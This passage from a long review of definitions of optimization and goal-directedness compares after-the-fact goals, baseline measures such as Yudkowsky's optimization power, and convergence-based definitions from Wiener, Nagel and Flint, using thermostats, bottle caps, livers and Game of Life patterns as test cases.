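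Restricting goals to states also excludes some reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at a single time doesn't show whether this has happened, because the records from earlier years may be lost or false.

The restriction is also easy to evade by describing states in more detail. The traveler who returns to San Francisco is slightly older and remembers the trip, so the state is different. We can then rank the two states however we like, and the preferences are no longer circular. The post's author later lost confidence in its two definitions of coherence but stood by the broad argument. The objection about detail still seems right. To restrict goals to outcomes, we need to choose a coarse list of outcomes before seeing the behavior.

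Even with a coarse list of outcomes, we can still choose a goal after the fact that makes a single run optimal. Suppose we count only how many 1s the three-digit machine prints. If it prints 101, we can give it the goal of printing exactly two 1s. That output is then optimal, though tied with 011 and 110.

### Fixing the environment

The restriction is more effective if a policy must serve the same goal from several starting points and we also fix what its actions do. Suppose a room can be cold, OK or warm. Heating raises the temperature by one level unless the room is already warm, and leaving the heat off lowers it by one level unless the room is already cold. A policy chooses whether to heat at each of the three temperatures, so there are eight policies. We judge each policy by the temperature one step later.

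| If cold | If OK | If warm | Ranking of temperatures that makes the policy optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Heat | Heat | Warm, OK, cold |
| Heat | Heat | Off | OK, warm, cold |
| Heat | Off | Off | OK, cold, warm |
| Off | Heat | Heat | Warm, cold, OK |
| Off | Off | Heat | Cold, warm, OK |
| Off | Off | Off | Cold, OK, warm |
| Heat | Off | Heat | None |
| Off | Heat | Off | None |

Only the constant goal fits the last two policies, because any other goal would need preferences that run in a circle, like the traveler's. If we also exclude constant goals, the definition rules out these two policies, where before it ruled out none.

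Both restrictions are necessary. If the goal could depend on the action as well as the resulting temperature, the after-the-fact goal would fit all eight policies. If we could choose what the system believes, we could fit a goal to the policy "heat, off, heat" by supposing that the system wants the room to be OK and believes that heating cools a warm room and that an OK room stays OK with the heat off. McGregor and colleagues allow this choice of beliefs when they vary the environment along with the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method for inferring rewards from behavior, generally takes the environment as given.

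But six of the eight policies still pass, including "off, off, off", so a heater whose switch is stuck off counts as an optimizer for cold rooms. Fixing the environment and restricting goals to outcomes limits after-the-fact goals but doesn't eliminate them.

### Fixing the class of goals in advance

The third reply is to decide which goals count before looking at the system. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) uses a very broad class of goals. It allows any reward function that gives each state a number between 0 and 1, as long as at least two states get different numbers. This excludes constant rewards, but not rewards that vary only over states the system can't affect. For example, every thermostat maximizes a reward for cheese on the moon, because nothing a thermostat does changes that reward. A better requirement is that at least one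 policy available to the system would earn less reward than another.

Neither version blocks after-the-fact goals, because we can still give the highest reward to whatever state the system reaches. Blocking them requires a small class of permitted goals. If the class contains ten goals, each with a single best policy, then at most ten policies can pass, however many are possible. In the heating example, if the only permitted goals are those that rank OK highest, then the only policies that pass are the two that heat a cold room and switch off in a warm one, and the stuck switch fails.

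Restricting the definition to a list of goals can make it undergenerate, meaning that it fails to count some real optimizers. Filan's engineer worries about a controller that has acquired a metric nobody intended, like the maze agent that learned to seek red objects. If "reach something red" isn't on the list, the definition may miss the system it was supposed to find. One alternative is to allow every goal but penalize each by the length of its description, so that a goal constructed after the fact gets a penalty about as large as the description length of the behavior it was copied from.

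*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that any such choice is part of a reference frame, so whether a system is an agent depends on the frame. It quotes a similar remark by Zadeh (1963), that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A definition can still be useful despite this dependence, provided researchers state their class of goals before seeing what the heater does. Two researchers can then disagree about which class is better and still test the same heater against both.

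None of these three replies rules out a system with only one possible output. A rock that can only stay put is optimal for every goal in every class and every environment, unless we require at least one available alternative to do worse. To apply that requirement, we have to specify the rock's alternatives. If we say that the rock in the pipe could have rolled away, it has two possible outputs, and staying put reduces the flow of water more. The rock then qualifies again as maximizing a goal, this time a goal about an outcome in its real environment.

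## Checking definitions that compare the outcome with a baseline

A rock that blocks a pipe maximizes a goal about the flow of water, provided we say that the rock could have rolled away. Under a more demanding kind of definition, we also compare the outcome with a baseline. A system then optimizes for a goal to the extent that the goal is achieved better than it would be without the system, or with something random in its place. A thermostat no longer optimizes for cheese on the moon, because the moon would have just as much cheese without it. But a bottle cap still counts as an optimizer, because it makes a great difference to whether water stays in the bottle.

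### Optimization power

The best-known measure of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. The optimization power of reaching outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the probability under the baseline. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the second best, the chance of doing at least that well is 2/8, so the system scores 2 bits.

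Suppose an open one-liter bottle of water stands in a 50,000-liter room, and each water molecule would eventually be equally likely to be anywhere in the room. A given molecule then has a 1/50,000 chance of being in the bottle, so a cap that keeps it there scores log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, for that molecule. If the molecules move independently, their scores add up, and a liter of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ of them. By comparison, a chess program scores about 20 bits for winning a game that random moves would win once in a million tries.

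A high score isn't enough for Yudkowsky, because any string of thirty coin tosses scores 30 bits if we rank it first after seeing it. Yudkowsky therefore adds two conditions for describing something in terms of goals. First, stating what the system wants and how powerful it is must shorten our total description of events, even counting the length of that statement. Second, there must be no better description that doesn't mention goals. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say that, and it adds nothing to say that the coin wants to. The cap would presumably fail the second condition. Yudkowsky uses a different word, "optimized", for objects that are useful to people, such as a Toyota Corolla.

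These conditions depend partly on who is describing the system. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals to a human to predict them, because it could model the brain like the moving parts of a machine.

One reader pointed out that a high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. If we know any optimizer in the situation would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer.

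### Goals as hypotheses about a structure

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, arrived at a related proposal from ethics. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. In a purely physical world such as the Game of Life, nobody supplies a list of who has preferences, so Oesterheld infers them from patterns of cells. A utility function u is treated as a hypothesis about a structure s, and Bayes's rule gives its probability:

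P(u | s) = P(s | u) P(u) / P(s).

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have picked s. P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before we look at s, and it is lower for goals that take longer to describe. P(s) is the overall probability of the structure s.

The other structures that the chooser could have picked serve as the baseline. Entropy, a measure of physical disorder, usually increases whatever structure is present, so we don't normally think that a structure has the goal of increasing it. The formula gives the same result. Suppose eight structures are possible, only s achieves goal A, and all eight achieve goal B equally well. A chooser with goal A picks s with probability 1, while one with goal B picks it with probability 1/8. If A and B were equally plausible beforehand, observing s makes A eight times as probable as B. The goal "be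 exactly this structure" would also have P(s | u) = 1, but its long description makes it implausible from the start.

Oesterheld deliberately equates the hypothesis that u is the structure's goal with the hypothesis that an entity with the goal of maximizing u chose the structure. Somebody chose the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, so the formula should still give that goal a high probability. The designer did have that goal, but that doesn't make the cap an optimizer.

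Oesterheld hopes that meaningless structures will get high probabilities only for constant utility functions, which don't affect any decision. But he also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of whole worlds. This is hard to check because no computer can calculate the formula exactly.

### Search efficiency

A more recent measure compares costs instead of probabilities. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, want to compare the intelligence of living things without assuming that intelligence requires a brain. They define search efficiency as

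K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent),

where τ_agent is the average cost at which the organism reaches a goal state and τ_blind is the average cost for a random walk with the same moves available. If the organism does no better than chance, K is 0. Each additional point means that it is ten times as efficient.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is an amoeba that follows a chemical gradient to food 100 micrometers away, about ten times its own length. It arrives in around 100 seconds. They estimate, from measurements of how such cells wander, that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, which puts K at about 2.2 to 2.3. Another common formula for random walks halves this estimate, which lowers K by only 0.3.

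The second example is a flatworm that loses its head in a barium chloride solution and grows a barium-tolerant one within 37 days. About 2,700 gene transcripts are either more active or less active in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance depends on changing the right ten of these, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all, so K is about 21.

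This result depends heavily on the assumed number of genes. The same calculation gives a K of about 9 for five genes and about 44 for twenty. If a million of the combinations worked instead of one, K would fall by 6. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider their assumptions conservative, but they acknowledge that K is only as good as the random walk used to calculate it. They think it is a virtue of K that researchers who use it must state such choices openly.

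K can also be high for things that aren't alive. Suppose a ball rolls down a slope in ten steps, while a random walk that can go up or down takes 100 on average to reach the bottom. Then K is 1. But the random walk may include only physically possible moves. If we say that a ball can't roll uphill by itself, the random walk also goes straight down, and K is 0. Chis-Ciure and Levin start from organisms and base the goals on what the organisms need, so K measures how well a system searches once we have decided that it is searching for something.

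### The cap, the reply and the liver

Filan's argument against baseline definitions begins with the cap, which meets them even though its designer did the optimizing. Filan then considers the reply that the cap isn't an optimizer because we can describe it more simply as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimizer. This is essentially Yudkowsky's second condition, and Orseau and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. Filan grants that the reply excludes the cap but is uncomfortable with the reasoning. Some systems fall short of their goals in complicated ways that are easy to predict from their source code, and Filan thinks they should still count as optimizers. The engineer with a trained controller is in a similar position, since anyone who has all of a network's weights can compute its outputs without mentioning a goal, even if the network is a dangerous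 optimizer.

The liver is a counterexample that the reply doesn't cover. A mechanical description of this complex organ would be long. Its owner's income depends on it, and given how the rest of the body works, it is hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would raise the owner's bank balance much further. The liver therefore scores extremely well as an optimizer of the bank balance. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion. It helps its owner earn money because evolution favored bodies that survive and reproduce, and a working body helps people earn.

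The liver is a counterexample to any definition that relies on the baseline comparison alone. It is less clearly a counterexample to Yudkowsky's measure combined with both conditions. "It maximizes the bank balance" is a short description, but we can't use it to predict what the liver will do unless we also know a great deal of physiology, and then we can make the prediction without mentioning the bank balance. The liver may therefore fail the first condition, that mentioning the goal must shorten the total description.

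### Repairs from the discussion

One reader replied that optimizers produced both the cap and the liver, and suggested that a large difference from the baseline shows only that a system is downstream of an optimizer. Filan objected that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of something that optimizes for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without the crust. The reader added that the system must also be causally downstream, meaning that the optimizer helped bring it about. This condition excludes the crust, which is much older than any hotel chain, and the rock that happens to fit a pipe.

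The amended version describes a bottle cap reasonably well, but it doesn't define an optimizer. It also doesn't help Filan's engineer, because a training procedure produced the controller, and every trained controller comes from an optimizer, whether or not the controller has a metric of its own.

Another suggestion was to look at *causal mediation*, or what lies between a system and its effects. On this view, we should call the liver a health optimizer rather than a bank balance optimizer, because it affects the bank balance only by affecting health. But it affects health only by changing the blood, and changes the blood only through particular chemical reactions. If we always prefer the nearer effect, everything becomes an optimizer of its own immediate physical effects.

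The reader who proposed this saw the problem and suggested penalizing complicated goals, with complexity measured by the concepts the observer already has. To most people, "health" is simpler than a list of chemical reactions, but a medical scientist may find the list simple enough. The same liver would then have different goals for different observers. Mediation also doesn't help with the cap, which acts on the water directly. And it may misclassify a person saving for a house, who affects the bank balance only through intermediate steps such as going to work.

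A further proposal was that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two options that affect it, and link what it senses to the option it takes in a way that tends to improve some objective. This rules out both of Filan's cases, because the cap senses nothing and has only one option, while the liver senses the blood, which is a very poor indicator of the bank balance. The thermostat and the square-root program would still count as optimizers. Bubbles rising in water are less clear, since they count only if we say that they had the option of moving another way. The proposal also moves away from the baseline comparison, since we now have to know what happens inside the system.

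### Optimizers that make no difference

The baseline comparison also misses some optimizers. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility. In one version, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. A neuroscientist had secretly put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. The chip never activates, so Alice seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

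In Filan's version, a fairly good go player thinks about each move and chooses moves that make winning more likely. Unknown to the player, the go master Shin Jinseo stands behind them, ready to take over if they vanish or start playing badly. Removing the player would therefore make their side more likely to win. Suppose the player wins 60% of such games and Shin would win 99%. A win by the player then scores −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.01 bits. If we rank losing above winning, a loss scores about 6.6 bits, so the player looks more like an optimizer for losing.

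Someone responded that letting Shin play would be better if the player's only goal were for their side to win, but that the player may still be optimizing strongly for a different goal, such as winning unaided. To keep this from justifying every behavior, the responder requires the goal to be simple. But they admit that the response doesn't properly account for a mistaken player, who wants their side to win but doesn't know about Shin.

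In a second story, Alice has lived all her life in a room with one button, and people outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates nice paintings. In fact, it destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she keeps pressing it. If we look only at the difference she makes, she seems to want to destroy paintings. To avoid this conclusion, we could average over all the worlds in which she might have received such evidence, but then we have to choose how probable each world is. Or we could use her own probabilities, but then we have to extract her beliefs from her brain.

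Backups also occur outside thought experiments. If a room has two thermostats with separate heaters, and either can keep the room warm, then removing one changes almost nothing. Each therefore scores close to zero, although together they keep the room warm. We could remove both at once, but to identify the second thermostat as a backup, we would first have to recognize that it works toward the same goal. Filan thinks that the definition in *The ground of optimization* handles the go player correctly, and Flint offers it as an answer to the cap and liver examples too.

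### Choosing the baseline, the outcomes and the ranking

Even for a single measure, the score depends on several choices. Yudkowsky compares the outcome with a random selection from all possible outcomes. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* instead compares it with what would happen if the process weren't present. These baselines differ for a bottle cap, because a bottle without its cap still holds nearly all its water a minute later. The following scores are for the same cap, with invented probabilities.

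| Baseline | Outcomes | Preferred outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the room | Position of one molecule | In the bottle | 15.6 bits |
| Each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the room | Positions of all the molecules | All in the bottle | About 5 × 10²⁶ bits |
| The bottle stands open for a minute | Position of one molecule | In the bottle | Almost 0 bits |
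| The bottle stands open for a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that water remains | Some water or none | Some water | 10 bits |
| Each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the room | Position of one molecule | Outside the bottle | 0 bits |

It can be hard to construct a baseline that describes the world without the optimizer. Suppose a friend drives us to the airport through a city we don't know. We can't predict the turns, but we expect to arrive because we know where the friend is trying to go. For the baseline, we imagine a car that turns at random, which means ignoring the friend's goal while keeping everything else we know. We can do this only if we have already identified the friend as the optimizer. The measure is therefore better for checking a suspected optimizer than for finding one.

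*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reviews several measures, and the discussion of the post includes the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. A critic objected that probabilities depend on the observer, so the score isn't a fact about the robot. The reply was that we can run a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice and recording what happens with and without the robot. This works well for robots and bottle caps, but we can't repeat the history of life without natural selection. The experiment also wouldn't solve the problem of the go player, because it would correctly show that the player's side does better without them.

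If we count outcomes equally instead of weighting them by their baseline probabilities, we can inflate the score by adding outcomes to the list. Suppose the best outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and we add 1,023 ways in which they might break. Anything that doesn't break those laws then scores 10 bits. Weighting by probability removes this problem, but the score is then reliable only if the baseline is right.

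The score depends just as much on how outcomes are ranked. Suppose one button produces the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, although both are equally easy to press. Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by saying that effort is a different quantity, and that the measure covers only how small a target the system hit.

A ranking also makes it hard to combine results over time. According to *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), we can only pick an arbitrary quantile, such as the worst or median moment. A thermostat that fails for an hour every day looks perfect by its median moment and terrible by its worst.

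Utilities contain more information than a ranking, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to include them. They measured each utility from that of the worst outcome and calculated what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 4. Reaching the best one scores −log₂(4/5), or 0.32 bits. An outcome that can never happen shouldn't affect the score, but adding one with utility −1,000 raises it to 1.58 bits. The post describes such additions as making the score arbitrarily low, but by its formula they raise the score toward Yudkowsky's score.

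A follow-up lists six requirements for a measure based on utilities. The score should vary continuously. It should stay the same if we multiply all utilities by a positive number, or if we add a constant to them. It should be zero when expected utility equals the baseline's, and higher expected utility should always give a higher score. Finally, if an action leads to one of several results by chance, its score should be the average of their scores.

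They proved that any measure that satisfies all six requirements is just expected utility, shifted and rescaled. The sixth requirement means that the measure is an average of scores given to each outcome. The fifth means that this average must rank every gamble exactly as expected utility does, which is possible only if the scores are rescaled utilities. Such a measure could still be useful, since the scale could depend on the baseline in some interesting way. But MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel take the result as moderately strong evidence that a more informative measure has to give up at least one requirement.

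Yudkowsky's measure can give a higher average score to an action with lower expected utility. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the worst or the best outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2, but its average score is 0.79 bits.

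Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, suggested dropping the averaging requirement. His measure of positive optimization is the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would achieve at least the same expected utility, where the size of a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This measure is zero whenever an action lowers expected utility, however far it falls, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract a second term in those cases, the smallest change that would bring expected utility back up to the baseline's. The combined measure satisfies the other five requirements but still counts the bottle cap as an optimizer. In the 50,000-liter room, a cap that gives a molecule a 99.9% chance of being in the bottle scores about 10 bits, and the score grows without limit as that chance approaches 100%.

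## Checking definitions based on convergence to a target

Definitions based on convergence count a system as an optimizer if it tends to reach the same outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. This distinguishes a person saving for a house, who will try to earn back lost money, from the bottle cap, which does well on baseline measures but doesn't bring the water back if someone spills a little.

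The idea dates from the 1940s. It excludes the cap, but it has trouble with marbles and pendulums.

### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define purpose for both machines and living things. They call behavior active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone's behavior is passive. Active behavior is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event.

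This definition is still very broad, because a battery-powered toy car that drives into a wall and stays there ends up in a definite relation to the wall. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their wording is vague, and they put more emphasis on *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls the behavior. A target-seeking torpedo has negative feedback, but the toy car doesn't, because nothing about the wall affects how it drives. They also exclude clocks, because the hands don't move toward any particular final position.

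Whether a thermostat qualifies depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A thermostat alone only controls energy that stays in the furnace, so its behavior is passive. A thermostat and an oil furnace together supply their own energy and have feedback, so they qualify.

Feedback doesn't guarantee success. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots, its correction may overshoot by even more, and its swings grow until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing so widely when they lift a glass of water that they spill it. The patients have a purpose even though the glass never reaches their mouths.

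The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the paper in 1950. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complain that Taylor objects to almost everything in the paper. Among other things, he objected to their use of the word "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. Both seem to be weak points, because anything that stops moving has reached a final condition and has a definite position relative to everything around it.

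According to Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), Rosenblueth and Wiener also noted that a weapon could be organized to kill innocent people even if its designer never intended this. The machine's goal then depends on how it behaves and not on what its designer wanted, which matters for Filan's engineer.

### Nagel's conditions

The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed this approach in a 1961 book and returned to it in lectures in 1977. It uses two conditions, which Tugby summarizes. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if, within some range, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome.

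One example of a goal-directed system is the one that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and both rates change when the animal drinks or sweats. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel used the knee-jerk reflex, which doesn't persist, to show that a process isn't goal-directed merely because a program controls it.

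But a marble in a bowl meets both conditions. It reaches the bottom from any side and rolls back if someone pushes it. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel conceded that without a further condition, the term "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and therefore be superfluous.

Nagel also required the variables that control the system to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor isn't connected to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. In a simple pendulum, by contrast, the laws of nature determine how strongly gravity pulls the weight back from each position.

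Bedau found it unclear which variables have to be independent. He tried several readings of the condition and added some variants, but each gives a wrong result.

| Added condition | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
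| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The blood-water system fails, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most real goal-directed systems fail, because they balance disturbances when they work properly |
| The two are independent except for the balance that the system's own structure creates | A marble in a bowl passes, because the balance disappears if someone shatters the bowl |
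| The causal link between disturbance and restoration isn't simple and direct | A pendulum passes if its length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

Bedau concludes that no amount of added machinery turns a pendulum into a goal-directed system. He suggests that value is missing, because nothing benefits when the pendulum comes to rest. If an animal kept its balance using an organ like a marble in a bowl, the marble would move exactly as it would in an ordinary bowl, but it would be part of a goal-directed system.

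This explains the difference between the marble and the organ, but it doesn't help the engineer. The engineer needs to know if a controller seeks red objects instead of doors, even if the controller benefits nobody.

Nagel himself wasn't sure that the distinction was objective. He observed that people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed before Newton, and stopped doing so as physics improved.

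Nagel's conditions can also exclude systems that do have a goal. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole but no mouse ever comes out. We can't explain why the cat counts as being after a mouse just by saying that it would catch one if one appeared. If its owner offered it salmon at that moment, it would forget the mouse it had been waiting for. It would also go after a bowl of cream, though it isn't crouching there for cream. Adding "unless some obstacle intervenes" would require us to list every possible obstacle, and defining an obstacle as anything that keeps the cat from catching a mouse would make the condition trivially true.

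### Flint's definition

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. The system must also continue to evolve toward the same target set despite perturbations.

Flint's first example is the square-root program. Flint wants to analyze the whole system, so the configurations are arrangements of all the atoms in the computer, not just values of x. The basin contains the arrangements in which a working computer is running the program, and the target set contains those in which the computer's memory also holds the right answer.

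A larger example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day, and the chamber still ends up with a house in it.

A review published with the post points out that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that stays inside the basin after a perturbation will converge from there anyway. And if we define the basin as all the states from which the system reaches the target, the system converges from anywhere in the basin by definition. Defining an obstacle as anything that keeps the cat from its mouse has a similar problem. The only substantial requirement left is that the target set be smaller than the basin.

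That requirement excludes the bottle cap. The target set is all arrangements in which the water is in the bottle, and the water ends up there only if it starts there. The rock on the beach fails for the same reason, but the ball in the valley passes.

Flint declines to give a verdict on the liver, and so also avoids the engineer's question, which is about one part of a larger system. Flint offers a partial substitute called *duality*, the extent to which we can separate what does the optimizing from what it acts on. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic, and a tree isn't. The engineer could use duality to ask whether the controller is the part that does the optimizing, but Flint doesn't give a test for identifying that part.

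### Counting the states

Flint doesn't give a formula for how much smaller the target set must be, but we can compare the two sets by counting. Suppose we divide the valley into 256 positions, and the ball always comes to rest in the same one. A simple score is

log₂(number of states in the basin / number of states in the target set),

which gives log₂(256/1), or 8 bits. For the cap, the two sets are the same, so the score is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. The same cap scored 15.6 bits per molecule against a random baseline.

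Counting states correctly ranks the ball with a robot above the ball alone, but the difference is small. Suppose there are four possible arrangements of barriers in the valley. One has no barrier, and each of the others keeps the ball from reaching the bottom from half of the positions. This gives 4 × 256 = 1,024 states, and the target set contains four, one for each arrangement. The ball alone reaches the target from 256 + 3 × 128 = 640 states, which gives 7.3 bits. With a robot that lifts it over barriers, the ball reaches the target from all 1,024, which gives 8 bits. Flint's own measure of robustness, which is based on how many ways and how much we can disturb a system without changing where it ends up, separates the two cases more clearly.

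The cap's score of 0 also depends on the target we choose. If someone shakes the capped bottle, the water eventually settles. With "water lying still at the bottom" as the target, the capped bottle is an optimizing system for the same reason as the ball in the valley. One reader noted that a satellite similarly converges to a pile of wreckage, because drag eventually brings it down. If we can choose the target after seeing what the system does, almost anything that loses energy to friction will count as an optimizing system, which is the equilibrium problem again.

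### The Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) turned Flint's idea into an exact definition. The Game of Life suits this purpose because it is deterministic and has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment, which both consist of cells.

The candidate optimizer is a pattern p with finitely many live cells. Its surroundings are another pattern c, called the context. To combine them, we put p into c, clear a border one cell wide around p's live cells, and leave the rest of c as it was. We can write c(p) for the resulting board. A *property* P is a set of boards. Then

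p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the board c(p) reaches P after some number of steps.

The contexts take the place of disturbances. For example, a context can include a moving pattern that hits p fifty steps later. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P.

Krakovna and Kumar match patterns to Flint's examples. A *block*, a two-by-two square of live cells, corresponds to the bottle cap because it stays as it is but can easily be destroyed. A *glider*, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the board, corresponds to the satellite because it doesn't return to its path after something deflects it. An *eater* corresponds to the ball in the valley because it destroys gliders that reach it along a certain path and then recovers its shape, leaving only the eater on the board.

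Counting gives the expected results for an eater and a block. Suppose a single glider approaches an eater from one of eight distances. The eight possible boards all become the same board, so the eater scores 3 bits. If the board instead contains a block and one of eight unchanging patterns, each too far away to affect the block, the eight boards stay different and the block scores 0 bits.

The block differs somewhat from a bottle cap, however, because it can recover from losing a cell. If someone deletes one of its cells, the other three each have two live neighbors and survive. The empty corner has three live neighbors, so it comes alive and restores the block. The intact block and its four damaged versions all become the same block, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. But if someone adds a live cell against one side, two of the block's cells have four live neighbors and die. Krakovna and Kumar's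 definition doesn't test for deletions directly, because a context changes only what surrounds the pattern.

Most patterns are less resilient than this. A reader who knew the game well reported that changing any cell typically makes the pattern disintegrate into debris. As of 2021, no one knew whether any pattern other than the empty board could recover from a change to any single cell.

### The empty board

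The first version of Krakovna and Kumar's post listed the empty board as an optimizing system. The target set contained only the empty board, and the basin also contained boards with small, isolated groups of live cells, which die out.

A reader then asked whether the block would also count as an optimizing system if it were robust in this way. Krakovna and Kumar realized that it is robust, as long as the extra cells are far enough away. Suppose we either leave a block alone or add one live cell at any of 255 distant places. After one step, any extra cell is dead and all 256 boards are identical. The block now scores 8 bits, as much as the ball in the valley. The same calculation works for any finite pattern, so they withdrew the example.

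Another reader was willing to count every finite pattern as an optimizing system, but suggested separating the parts of a board that don't affect each other. The reader imagined two planets 20 light-years away that are about to collide. The universe as a whole converges on this collision whatever people on Earth do, but we can treat the planets as one optimizing system and the Earth as another. Similarly, the death of a distant cell would count toward the empty region around it, not toward the block.

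This solves the problem for the block, but the empty region still counts as an optimizing system. To exclude it, we could count only the recoveries that wouldn't happen without the pattern. The eater's recovery would count because the glider keeps going if we remove the eater, while the block's wouldn't because the distant cell dies anyway. The empty region has no pattern to remove, so none of its recoveries would count.

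But this brings back the baseline comparison and its problems. If one eater is behind another on a glider's path, removing the first makes little difference, because the second will eat the glider. The first eater is in the same position as the go player with Shin Jinseo standing behind them. This comparison also requires dividing the board into a pattern and its surroundings, whereas Flint wanted to judge whole systems.

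### Measuring the target set

Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size of a property. The simplest option is to count the boards in it. They also consider averaging the number of live cells on those boards, averaging the area of the smallest rectangle containing all the live cells, or measuring how complex the property is to describe. A reader suggested taking the logarithm of the number of boards, as physicists do for entropy, which gives the scores in bits used above.

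These options can give different sizes for the same set. A set containing one enormous pattern is small if we count board states but large if we count live cells. Counting states also fails on an infinite board. The target "a glider somewhere on the board" includes infinitely many states, and so does its basin, so their ratio is undefined. We would have to limit the board to a finite region, and the score could then depend on the region.

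It also matters whether a definition requires a system to reach its target or to stay there. Krakovna and Kumar's definition requires only that the board reach P at some step. By that standard, an ordinary clock converges on twelve o'clock. Its hands reach twelve from any of 720 starting positions, which gives a score of log₂ 720, about 9.5 bits. Krakovna and Kumar also describe a stricter version in which the board must eventually remain in P. Twelve o'clock then fails as a target because the hands move on a minute later. If we enlarge the target to include every position that follows twelve o'clock, it contains all 720 positions and the score is 0. This agrees with Rosenblueth and colleagues, who excluded clocks for lacking a final condition.

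The score also depends on how finely we describe the states. If we divide the valley into 512 positions instead of 256, and the ball still stops in exactly one of them, it scores 9 bits. Halving the width of the positions again adds another bit. But if the bottom of the valley is a flat patch as wide as one of the original positions, and the ball can stop anywhere on it, the target set doubles too and the score stays at 8. Adding 64 possible velocities to the original 256 positions raises the score to 14 bits, because there are 16,384 starting states but still only one in which the ball is at rest at the bottom. Irrelevant details are less of a problem. For example, including a lamp that stays either on or off doubles both the basin and the target set, so the score doesn't change.

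### Convergence and reversible physics

If we describe the whole system in complete detail, convergence disappears. Daniel C explains in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) that the basic laws of physics are reversible, so different exact starting states always lead to different exact final states. If the ball starts in one of 256 exact states, the ball and valley together must end in one of 256 exact states, so the score is log₂(256/256), or 0 bits. The ball ends at the bottom each time, but friction has warmed the valley, and the motion of the atoms depends on where the ball started.

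This is a problem for a literal reading of Flint's definition, which covers physically closed systems and describes configurations in terms of atoms. We can avoid it by considering only part of the system, such as the ball, or by grouping exact states into *macrostates*, such as "ball at the bottom". But then whether the system counts as an optimizer depends on which part or grouping we choose.

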